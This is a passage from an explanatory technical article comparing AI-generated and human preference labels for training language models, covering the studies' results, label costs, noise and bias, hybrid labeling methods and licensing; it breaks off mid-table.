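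Lee and colleagues also tried Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on SFT after they corrected for length. This is a tie between human and AI labels, but it provides little evidence that they work equally well. The ties on summaries and helpfulness provide more, because both policies beat SFT on those tasks.

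### Why didn't the less accurate reward models train worse policies?

Lee and colleagues also tested each reward model on pairs left out of its training, counting how often it gave the higher score to the answer people had picked.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Which policy people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Neither |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | Neither |
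| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | The one trained on AI labels |

On helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels did not train a better policy than the one trained on AI labels, even though it was wrong on less than a quarter of pairs and the other was wrong on nearly a third. There are several possible reasons for this.

One possible explanation is that the test favored human labels. The test labels came from the same pool of people, following the same instructions, as the labels that trained the human-feedback reward model. That reward model could gain accuracy by learning the pool's habits, such as a preference for a certain tone, which the people who later rated the policies may not have shared. Lee and colleagues call the gap natural for this reason. If this is the explanation, the two reward models should be about equally accurate on fresh labels from the later raters.

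Another possibility is that the extra errors fell on pairs where people barely cared which answer won. This can't explain much of the gap on helpfulness. Suppose people split 55 to 45 on a close pair. A reward model that picks the less popular answer loses only 10 points of expected accuracy on that pair, so it would have to make that mistake on 82% of all pairs to end up 8.2 points behind overall. But if that many pairs were so close, even a perfect reward model would reach only about 63%, and one of the reward models achieved 76.0%. Near ties could account for the 2.4-point gap on harmlessness, which would require only about a quarter of the pairs to be close.

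A third explanation is that the test used different answers from the ones the reward model scores in reinforcement learning. The test pairs came from an existing dataset, while in reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers. One reward model could be less accurate than another on the dataset's pairs but equally accurate on the policy's answers. If so, accuracy on pairs of the policy's answers should predict the final result much better than accuracy on the dataset's pairs.

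One of the side experiments fits this explanation. The reward model trained on AI labels from the short summary prompt was 77.9% accurate on the test pairs, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning, but people preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Neither reward model had learned from human labels, so familiarity with the human labelers is an unlikely cause.

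Soft labels could also have helped. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. A reward model trained on soft labels might rank more pairs wrongly and still estimate more accurately how much better one answer is than another. If so, rounding the AI labels to 0 or 1 should make the policy worse even if accuracy stays the same, and RLHF should do better than RLAIF if the human labels are soft too, made by averaging several people's votes on each pair.

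The policies may have been too small to benefit from better labels, which is the explanation that matters most in practice. PaLM 2 XS may have been capable of only the more obvious improvements, such as covering more of the post, and any reasonable reward model would encourage those. If so, labels of very different quality will train similar small policies, but better labels will help more with larger policies or harder tasks. The small labeler's result supports this explanation, because its reward model was only 66.4% accurate, yet its policy did as well as the large labeler's at equal length. The comparison of the two prompts is weak evidence against it, because labels that differed by only two points of agreement produced policies that people could tell apart.

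The experiment can't show which of these explanations are right, and more than one may be. Whatever the cause, developers shouldn't reject AI labels just because the resulting reward model does worse on an old set of human labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

### Labels from a very small model

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), an even weaker labeler appears to match people. The labeler, which the title calls a "teacher" although it only picks between answers and doesn't write any, is OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters that is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

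Tao and Li split about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpful and harmless preference pairs into two parts. They trained OPT-125M on the first part with its human labels, using SFT and then DPO. They then used OPT-125M to relabel the second part without the human labels. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one whose probability had risen by the larger factor from SFT to DPO. They used DPO to train larger policies on the second part, once with OPT-125M's labels and once with the original human labels.

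Labels from the small model, OPT-125M, worked about as well as the human labels or better for training policies from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, including three newer models of about 7 billion. Larger labelers trained in the same way, up to Llama 3 8B, did little better than OPT-125M, and GPT-4, which was only prompted, sometimes did worse.

However, AI models judged the answers, and most of the scores came from a separate, larger reward model. In a second test, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, and every policy had a win rate near 50%. With only 100 prompts, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about what people prefer than the tie Lee and colleagues found.

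OPT-125M also did not replace human labels altogether, because it was trained on thousands of them. The study supports labeling some of the pairs by hand and training a small model on those labels to label the rest, which is similar to what a reward model does in ordinary RLHF. A small model without such training can be a poor labeler. The labels from PaLM 2 XS, for example, had low agreement with people's.

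When OPT-125M and the human labeler disagreed, Tao and Li judged the small model's choice to be the better answer nearly half the time, so the human labels on those pairs were barely more reliable than chance. A model trained on many such labels can average out some of the noise, which may be why OPT-125M's choices were about as good as the labels it learned from.

### Harder tasks and expert judgment

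Lee and colleagues trained small models to write one- or two-sentence summaries and single replies in a conversation, most of which any careful reader can judge. Chat models now write programs, analyze contracts and answer medical questions, and an ordinary rater may not notice a serious mistake. AI labelers have also become much better since then, so it's unclear whether their labels now compare better or worse with human ones. Lee and colleagues advised caution in medicine, law and employment, where they thought labels from carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

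Newer experiments that compare both kinds of label and use human raters are hard to find. Liu and colleagues wrote in an April 2026 survey that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue, the kinds of task Lee and colleagues had tested. The medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues comes close to a direct comparison in an expert field. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but the model needed reference answers to write rubrics that good, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading, so physicians still need to confirm the near tie.

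Other recent work uses human raters to evaluate the trained policy but has no policy trained on human labels. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison between a policy trained by reinforcement learning and the model it started from. By majority vote, people preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, and called the rest ties. A panel of four AI judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% and the original on 13.3%. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 85% of the time with people and 83% with the AI judges, so the main difference was that people called more ties. The test was small and the raters were not experts. The result shows that automated rewards can produce gains that people notice, but human labels might have produced larger ones.

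Evidence on expert judgment comes mostly from tests of labelers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher, after the discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

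The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%, based on scores from people who had not joined the same discussion. A more conventional calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. The other models were indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

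Before discussion, and with no filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs. A quick label from one expert would have been about as uninformative as a label from most of the models. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgments, and one author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than two researchers who have discussed a proposal. The better labels took about 90 hours of researchers' time, roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark.

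Preference labels for training compare two answers to the same prompt, and Fable 5 seems to have done particularly badly on such pairs. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals responded to different prompts, and it got 69% of those right. Since its overall score was 60%, it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the instructions warned them against this. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. In most chat labeling, answers should be judged on how well they address the prompt, so this failure may not carry over. The models also showed position bias, which probably does carry over. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' probabilities by up to 25 points.

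*TASTE* measures agreement, which Lee and colleagues' results show can be only loosely related to the quality of the final policy. But labels that match experts no more often than chance contain almost no information about what experts prefer, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

Experts can also be wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgment by results instead of by agreement. Models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding model carried them out. Models were scored on how much computing they needed to match the best human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the experts, though the 95% interval for its advantage is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). Designing experiments with feedback from each result is a different skill from rating a written proposal, but where a developer can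 find out which answer worked, that is a better check on a labeler than an expert's opinion.

### What published training recipes use

Developers have not settled on one kind of label. Some use no human preference labels on individual pairs, as with the pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. Anthropic trains Claude partly on Claude's own rankings.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open dataset from Nvidia, labeled entirely by humans. Three to five people labeled each sample independently. Labelers needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. They could search the internet to check answers. These are the areas where the ties between AI and human labels on Reddit summaries and everyday dialogue give the least reason to trust AI labels.

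Many recipes combine AI and human labels, and the best way to do so depends partly on cost. *RLTHF* (2025), for example, starts with AI labels and sends people the pairs the AI most likely got wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on preference data that people and AI models curated together. On a private set of human-labeled pairs, these reward models matched the human labels 71.0% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters and 81.2% at 8 billion. Policies trained with them also improved, though the improvement was measured on automatic benchmarks.

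ByteDance used both human and AI labels for Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), people compared answers to prompts covering the full range of general visual tasks. For prompts with a known correct answer, existing AI models checked each response against that answer, and the results became synthetic preference pairs. Checking a response against a known answer is much easier for an AI model than relying on its own judgment, so this is a sensible place to save human effort.

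Even the human labels in that recipe started from AI rankings. To speed up the work, ByteDance had its latest reward models rank the answers first and showed those rankings to the labelers. A tired or uncertain labeler may accept the suggested order, which would pass the reward model's mistakes into the next round of training as human feedback. Accepting it would also inflate any measure of how well the reward model agrees with people. A developer who works this way should have people label some pairs without seeing the AI's ranking, and measure agreement only on those.

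## What AI labels cost and what errors they carry

AI labels are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one pair of Reddit summaries cost about $0.06 with a language model and $0.67 with a person, at 2023 prices.

### The price of a label

| Item | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, one call | 830 tokens | $0.03 per 1,000 | $0.025 |
| Output, one call | 61 tokens | $0.06 per 1,000 | $0.004 |
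| AI label: two calls, one for each order | | | $0.057 |
| Human label: a post and two summaries | 304 words | $0.11 per 50 words | $0.67 |

The AI labeler's input is the instructions, the post and the two summaries, and its output is an explanation. For the human price, Lee and colleagues used the midpoint of Google Cloud's price range for classification work, $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. At these prices, labeling the 92,000 pairs in their summary dataset would cost about $5,300 with the model and $62,000 with people.

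Lee and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out the cost of training human labelers, paying experts more and setting up an AI labeler. They also used GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 supplied their labels. They counted one model call for each order of the summaries, but their method makes two, and the second includes the whole prompt again along with the explanation. If a provider charged for both in full, the AI label would cost about $0.11, a sixth of the human price instead of a twelfth. The human price of $0.67 covers one person's label, and careful projects pay several people to label each pair.

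The gap has since grown. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. By these rough figures, the AI label is at least 100 times cheaper. Expert labels can cost far more than $10, as the hour of work spent on each pair in *TASTE* suggests.

Human labor costs about the same from year to year, while models keep getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 per question, according to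 Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, far more than the 47-fold that the average rate would give.

None of these benchmarks measures preference labeling, and prices fall at very different rates across tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 24.5-fold drop per year on one set of mathematics problems and only a 3.2-fold drop on another. These drops are for a fixed level of ability, so a developer who always switches to the newest model may not save anything.

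Further price cuts hardly matter for ordinary labeling. At $0.01 each, AI labels for the 92,000 summary pairs would cost $920, and another 13-fold price drop would save about $850. Human labels for the same pairs would cost at least $92,000. Cheaper models help more when the labeler has to score every answer during training, as in d-RLAIF, or when a developer spends the savings on a better labeler.

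### Noise and bias

AI labels are cheap enough to collect in large numbers, which reduces the effect of noise but not bias. *Noise* is error that varies unpredictably from label to label, as when a tired person clicks the wrong answer. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction, as when a labeler regularly favors a certain style. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. In a lecture, Lambert describes this as a colloquial rule from early debates about RLAIF, so it is more a starting guess than a finding.

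Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer answers with bulleted lists to the same answers in paragraphs. The true share is 48%, but the AI labeler is off by 5 points and picks the bulleted answer 53% of the time. Each human label comes from a different person, chosen at random. For $n$ labels, a true share $p$ and a bias $b$, the typical error of the estimate is about

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

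The second term comes from chance and shrinks as the number of labels grows. The first term doesn't contain $n$ at all.

| What $1,000 buys | Standard error (from chance) | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels at $1 | 1.6 points | 0 | 1.6 points |
| 100 human labels at $10 | 5.0 points | 0 | 5.0 points |
| 100,000 AI labels at $0.01 | 0.16 points | 5 points | 5.0 points |

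The estimate from the 100,000 AI labels is very precise but biased, so it is only as accurate as an estimate from 100 human labels. Most of the AI budget is wasted, because the first 1,000 AI labels cost $10 and already bring the typical error down to 5.2 points, while the other $990 lowers it by only 0.2 points.

The 100 human labels even have an advantage over the AI labels, because they point in the right direction about twice as often as the wrong one, while the AI labels would almost always show a majority for bullets.

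A smaller bias would reverse the comparison. If the AI labeler were off by only 1 point, matching it would take 2,500 human labels, and the AI labels would be the better purchase at any price in the table. The developer therefore needs a rough estimate of the bias before deciding how to spend the money, and only human labels can provide one.

The same difference appears in training. Random labeling mistakes shrink the gap between two answers without changing which one is ahead. If 80% of people prefer one answer and labelers record a random fifth of their choices wrongly, that answer still wins 68% of the labels, so the reward model still scores it higher.

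Bias in the labels can change which format they favor, and reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. Suppose the SFT model uses bullets and paragraphs equally often, and the reward model learns exactly what the labels imply. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Lee and colleagues used, the ideal policy trained on the AI labels would use bullets about 10 times as often as paragraphs, whereas accurate labels would lead it to use bullets about a fifth as often as paragraphs. Real training usually stops short of the ideal policy, but a preference of a few percentage points in the labels can still make the model use one format noticeably more often.

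### Human labelers share biases too

There is good evidence that human labels are noisy. Lee and colleagues measured agreement among their three raters with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters give the same ranking and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.6 and 0.7, which for three raters means that two people's rankings of the same answers correlated at only about 0.40 to 0.55 on average.

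The appendix of *RLTHF* reports a more direct test. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets, Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They then flipped every label that the reward model disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% for summaries. Policies trained with DPO on the flipped labels had higher win rates against the SFT model than policies trained on the original labels (55.7% versus 51.0% on conversations, and 60.2% versus 59.4% on summaries). The difference on summaries could be due to chance. The difference on conversations suggests that many of the original labels were random errors that a model could correct by learning from the rest. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers, so flipping the labels may have helped partly by moving them closer to an AI model's preferences.

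The claim that human labels have little bias is weaker. If most labelers share a bias, a reward model learns it, and flipping labels that contradict the model's predictions would overrule the few people who didn't share it. Lee and colleagues' raters probably favored longer summaries, which would explain why correcting for length cut the win rates so much. Hiring more raters from the same pool would not remove the bias. Instructions can also bias a whole pool, as when older guidelines led Anthropic's labelers to reward evasive answers.

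*Hybrid Preferences*, from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that human labelers can also make mistakes on complex examples or content beyond their expertise. If a wrong answer sounds more confident than a right one, most non-experts may choose it and so make the same mistake.

AI labels are noisy too, since a small change to the prompt can alter the verdict. One practical advantage is that a developer can rerun the same labeler under controlled conditions, as in the test for position bias. Preferences for length or style are harder to remove than position bias because no simple swap separates them from quality.

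Lambert's rule is most useful for deciding what to check first. For human labels, the first check is whether labelers agree with one another. Agreement between repeated runs of an AI labeler is weak evidence that the labels are good, so the developer should look for kinds of answer that the labeler picks more often than people do.

### Sending the doubtful labels to people

A developer who can afford only a few thousand human labels has to choose which pairs to spend them on. *RLTHF*, which picks the pairs that the AI labeler probably got wrong, works in rounds:

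1. GPT-4o labels the pairs, following a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and sort the pairs by this gap.
4. They flip the labels with the most negative gaps automatically, and people label the pairs that come next.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look reliable, then sort the pairs again.

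The sorting works because a reward model learns the general pattern in its training labels and fits exceptions badly. A gap of +4 means the label matches that pattern. A gap near 0 means the pattern doesn't clearly favor either answer, and a gap of −3 means the model scores the other answer higher, even though this label was in its training data. The researchers set the cutoffs where the curve of sorted gaps bends sharply, because a real project has no full set of human labels to check against.

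The process ran on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labeled 4% of that quarter in each round. By the end, people had labeled about 9,700 conversation pairs (6% of the full dataset) and 6,500 summary pairs (7%). The last reward model then labeled the full dataset. At $1 per label, the human labels for the conversations would cost $9,700, compared with $161,000 for having people label every pair.

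The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows its win rates against SFT.

| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF*, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

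Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons on 4,000 test prompts per dataset, so each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Targeting clearly beat random selection on conversations. The lead over full human labeling is small on both datasets, and no human judges checked it. On summaries, the method did just as well when it started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, which alone gave a win rate of 56.4%.

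The 6–7% share is too optimistic because the researchers collected no new human labels. When the method required one, they looked it up in the existing dataset, which a reward model trained on all the human labels had already cleaned up through the flips described above. In a real project, people would label the hardest pairs without this help, and their labels would be noisier. The cleaning also explains why the reward models matched 88–90% of the test labels, while people labeling the same kind of summaries agree on only about 75% of pairs.

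How the human labels enter the training set matters as much as which pairs people label, because a few thousand correct labels have little effect when far more AI labels contradict them. *RLTHF* includes each human label four times and leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, accuracy on conversations rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, whereas the full method reached 87.7%.

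Sorting by gap finds labels that break the AI labeler's pattern, but it can't show that the pattern itself is wrong. If the AI labeler consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns this preference and gives large positive gaps to the labels that follow it. Those labels look reliable, so people don't review them. To guard against this, the researchers show people a small sample of the most confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. For 161,000 pairs, that is at most about 160 labels, enough to reveal a badly misunderstood task but too few to detect a 5-point bias.

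### Correcting the training loss

A newer method measures the bias in AI labels on a sample and subtracts it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to DPO. Survey statisticians have long used the same approach to combine a cheap, flawed measurement of everyone with an accurate measurement of a few.

In the example with bulleted lists, the AI labeler picks bullets on 53% of 100,000 pairs. The developer also has people label 1,000 similar pairs and runs the AI labeler on the same 1,000. On these, the AI labeler picks bullets 52% of the time and people pick them 47% of the time, so the AI labeler's rate is 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from 53% gives an estimate that people would pick bullets on 48% of the 100,000 pairs.

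Xia and colleagues do the same with the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L^{\text{large set}}_{\text{AI labels}} - \Big(L^{\text{human set}}_{\text{AI labels}} - L^{\text{human set}}_{\text{human labels}}\Big)$$

The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. Where the AI labeler and the person agree, the two losses cancel, so only the disagreements affect the correction.

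The human-labeled answers may come from different models than the AI-labeled ones, for example when a developer uses an old public dataset. To correct for this, Xia and colleagues weight each human-labeled pair. If a kind of answer is twice as common in the AI-labeled set as in the human-labeled set, each such answer gets a weight of 2, and a pair of them gets a weight of 4.

The theory behind the method rests on several assumptions:

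- The human labels are the right standard, and people gave them independently.
- Both sets use the same kinds of prompts.
- The human set includes every kind of answer that appears in the large set, though some may be rare.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy is flexible enough to express them.

A human-labeled set of doubtful pairs, like the ones *RLTHF* selects, would violate the third assumption and make the AI labeler look much worse than it is. A developer who uses both methods needs a separate random sample for the correction.

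Under these assumptions, Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The limit gets tighter with more labels of either kind, better weights, and an AI labeler that disagrees with people less often. In the bullet example, if the AI labeler and people disagree on 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.6 for the 1,000 human labels alone. If they disagree on 22%, as the largest PaLM 2 model and people did on summaries, the standard error is 1.5, so the 100,000 AI labels add little. AI labels probably add more in training, where a policy has to learn many patterns that 1,000 pairs can't cover.

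To test the method, Xia and colleagues deliberately biased AI labelers. The labeler for movie reviews favored the first answer, the one for summaries favored longer answers, and the one for dialogue favored text it was likely to write itself. About 20% of the training pairs had accurate labels. The standard DPO runs used the same accurate labels, mixed in with the biased ones.

| Task and judge | DPO, mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO, all labels accurate |
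|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The figures are win rates against the SFT model for movie reviews and against answers from the original datasets for the other tasks. The correction closed 28% to 55% of the gap between mixed and fully accurate labels. The dialogue gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, and each result comes from a single trained policy.

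Accurate labels on about 740 summary pairs (5%) raised the win rate by 2.4 points with Claude Haiku as judge and by 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna. With 10%, the gains were 5.5 and 2.2 points. The weights contributed little, about half a point on summaries.

These experiments also used models in place of people. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the "human" labels for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model supplied them for movie reviews. Both models also judged the results, so the judgments of GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training, are a fairer test. The results show that the correction can move a policy from one model's preferences toward another's. Real human labels are noisier than a model's, which would make the correction less precise. The biased labelers agreed with the accurate labels on only 63–67% of pairs, so a good labeler would leave less to correct.

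*RLTHF* suits a project whose AI labeler is broadly right but struggles with hard cases. The statistical correction is better when the developer suspects that the labeler is consistently biased. In both sets of experiments, adding human labels to a large pool of AI labels made poor use of the human labels.

### Licenses and values

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms of service that restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A preference label is an output, even if it is only the digit 1. An internal tool that summarizes a company's own documents may not count as a competitor, but a public chatbot probably would. Checking the current terms before collecting labels is important because developers can't remove the labels' influence from a model after training.

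Lambert says developers of open models commonly take training data from closed ones, so this question applies to many public datasets. UltraFeedback and Nectar, for example, consist of GPT-4's judgments. Someone who downloads them may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms, which makes the legal position less clear.

An open-weight labeler avoids the terms of a paid service, but its license may set other conditions. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on its outputs, but any such model they distribute must have a name that begins with "Llama". Many other open models have licenses without this condition. Human labels avoid these restrictions if the labelers don't consult a chatbot.

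AI labels also reflect values from the labeler's own training. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and one answer is blunt and the other encouraging. If Claude labels the pair, its choice partly reflects a constitution that Anthropic wrote. Written principles give the developer some control, but the label still depends on how the model interprets a word like "ethical" in each case.

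Human labels also reflect the values of the labelers and of whoever wrote their instructions, but a developer can choose which people to hire, ask them why they preferred an answer, and recruit from the country or profession that the model will serve. If many developers use the same AI labeler, their models will all learn its preferences, including the mistaken ones. Lambert notes that no one has studied whether human labels give developers finer control over a model's behavior in real products. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human labels later. A developer building for a particular group of users can recruit people from that group to check the AI labels, and look for topics on which the labels regularly differ from their judgments.

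## Ranking answers or copying a stronger model's answers

A developer with access to a strong model can have it label pairs of answers or write answers for the policy to copy. Comparing AI labels with human ones doesn't show which use of the strong model is better.

Having a model label a pair of answers may cost more than having it write one, because it has to read both answers, even though people find comparing answers easier than writing them. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 400 and the labeling instructions have 200. To write an answer, the model reads 100 tokens and produces 400. To label a pair in both orders, it reads 2,200 tokens and produces two. At the 2023 GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used, the answer costs about $0.027 and the label about $0.066. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, instead of twice as much, the answer and the label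 would cost about the same.

### Copying GPT-4 or learning from its labels

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested the choice directly. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that users had made public. The original answers came from GPT-3.5, and the researchers collected new ones from GPT-4 and Claude. They then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families in three ways:

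1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's labels on the other 90%.
3. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

The second method used only 10% of the prompts for SFT because using more made little difference. With Llama 7B, using all of them was barely better. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model, which worked better than two answers from the SFT model. The test was AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 was both the labeler and the judge. In a second set of experiments, Claude replaced GPT-4 in all of its roles.

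The second method, which used AI labels, beat the first by more than 10 points for most base models, whether GPT-4 or Claude did the labeling. Llama 7B was the exception and gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But the third method, which used no preference labels, matched or beat the second for every base model.

Sharma and colleagues then used GPT-4 as the teacher in the second method too, so it wrote the SFT answers and one answer in each pair. With this change, training on AI labels added little or nothing to SFT alone on GPT-4's answers. They found the same when Claude was both teacher and labeler.

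"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" concluded that AI labels help when the labeler is stronger than the teacher, the model that wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Popular SFT datasets of the time contained many GPT-3.5 answers, while the labels usually came from GPT-4. Part of the gain that developers attributed to AI feedback may therefore have come from bringing in a stronger model, which they could also have done by training on its answers.

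Sharma and colleagues warned against applying this result to human feedback, because the answers people write may be worse than the ones they prefer.

### Why labels added so little

Sharma and colleagues illustrated one explanation with a simulation in which a prompt has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher usually gives answers near the 80th percentile, and the policy gives answers near the 40th. One copy of the policy learns from 500,000 of the teacher's answers, and another from 500,000 pairs of the policy's own answers, with a perfectly accurate label on each pair.

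The copy trained on labels improves but stays well below the copy that imitates the teacher. The labels can show that an answer at the 50th percentile beats one at the 35th, but they can't reinforce an answer at the 80th percentile if the policy never produces one.

The formula for the ideal policy shows how strong this limit is. The simulation used $\beta = 0.1$, at which a 1-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, as in the South Africa example. If the policy originally gave the better answer once for every 1,000 times it gave the other, it now gives the better answer about 22 times as often as the other. If the original ratio was one in a billion, the better answer is still about 45,000 times rarer. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the better answer's odds further, but the reward model was trained on almost no answers of that quality, so its scores for them are largely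 unreliable.

The simulation also shows that training on labels should work better than SFT when some of the policy's own answers are above the 80th percentile. Training on labels can make those answers common, while SFT imitates the teacher's whole range, including its weaker answers.

This explanation fits the pipeline with GPT-3.5 as teacher, since none of the answers in the pairs were as good as GPT-4's. It fits less well when GPT-4 was the teacher, because every pair then included a GPT-4 answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests another reason for that result. It argues that DPO approximates SFT on the chosen answers when those answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the policy itself. As labeler, GPT-4 probably ranked its own answer above the weaker model's in most pairs. If so, Sharma and colleagues were comparing two ways of copying GPT-4, and the similar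 results aren't surprising.

Sharma and colleagues also investigated why Llama 7B gained so little. They swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B to test whether Llama 7B's own answers made poor training pairs or the model could not learn much from preferences. The table shows the win rates after DPO, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

| Model trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
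|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved the win rate by 2.6 points, which could be chance, while changing the model moved it by 23.5 points. Mistral 7B learned almost as well from the weaker model's pairs as from its own, so poor pairs were not Llama's main problem. Good answers may still matter, because if the swapped pairs followed the main design, GPT-3.5 wrote half the answers in both datasets and the swap changed only the other half.

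### Limits of the experiment

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the prompt and answer together were limited to 512 tokens. No people rated the results. GPT-4 was both labeler and judge, which should have helped the policies trained on its labels, but it may also have favored policies that had copied its writing.

Nearly all the results come from DPO on a fixed set of pairs. In a small test of reinforcement learning with a reward model, the best of five settings raised Mistral 7B's win rate by 3.4 points over SFT, compared with 14.4 for DPO. Sharma and colleagues suspected that limited compute caused the smaller gain, so the test is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do.

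Fixed preference pairs become outdated as the policy improves, but a developer can avoid this by working in rounds. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one such procedure. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt, the developer builds preference pairs from them and runs DPO, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. In the simulation, a first round might move the policy from the 40th percentile to the 50th. Its best answers would improve too, so the next labels could reinforce answers that the original policy almost never wrote.

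Fresh answers also reveal different mistakes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that training on fixed pairs mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. Such training may not correct errors that arise only in the model's own writing, such as an early mistake that makes the rest of a long answer wrong. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scoring fresh answers in the last stage of training. For chat, another model, Qwen3 32B, rated the policy's answers from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison.

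### When copying stops helping

Copying requires a teacher that is better than the policy, but preference training may not, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). Geng, Ivison and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining answers, using either SFT on the better answer in each pair or DPO on both answers. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

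| Starting model | Before training | SFT on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
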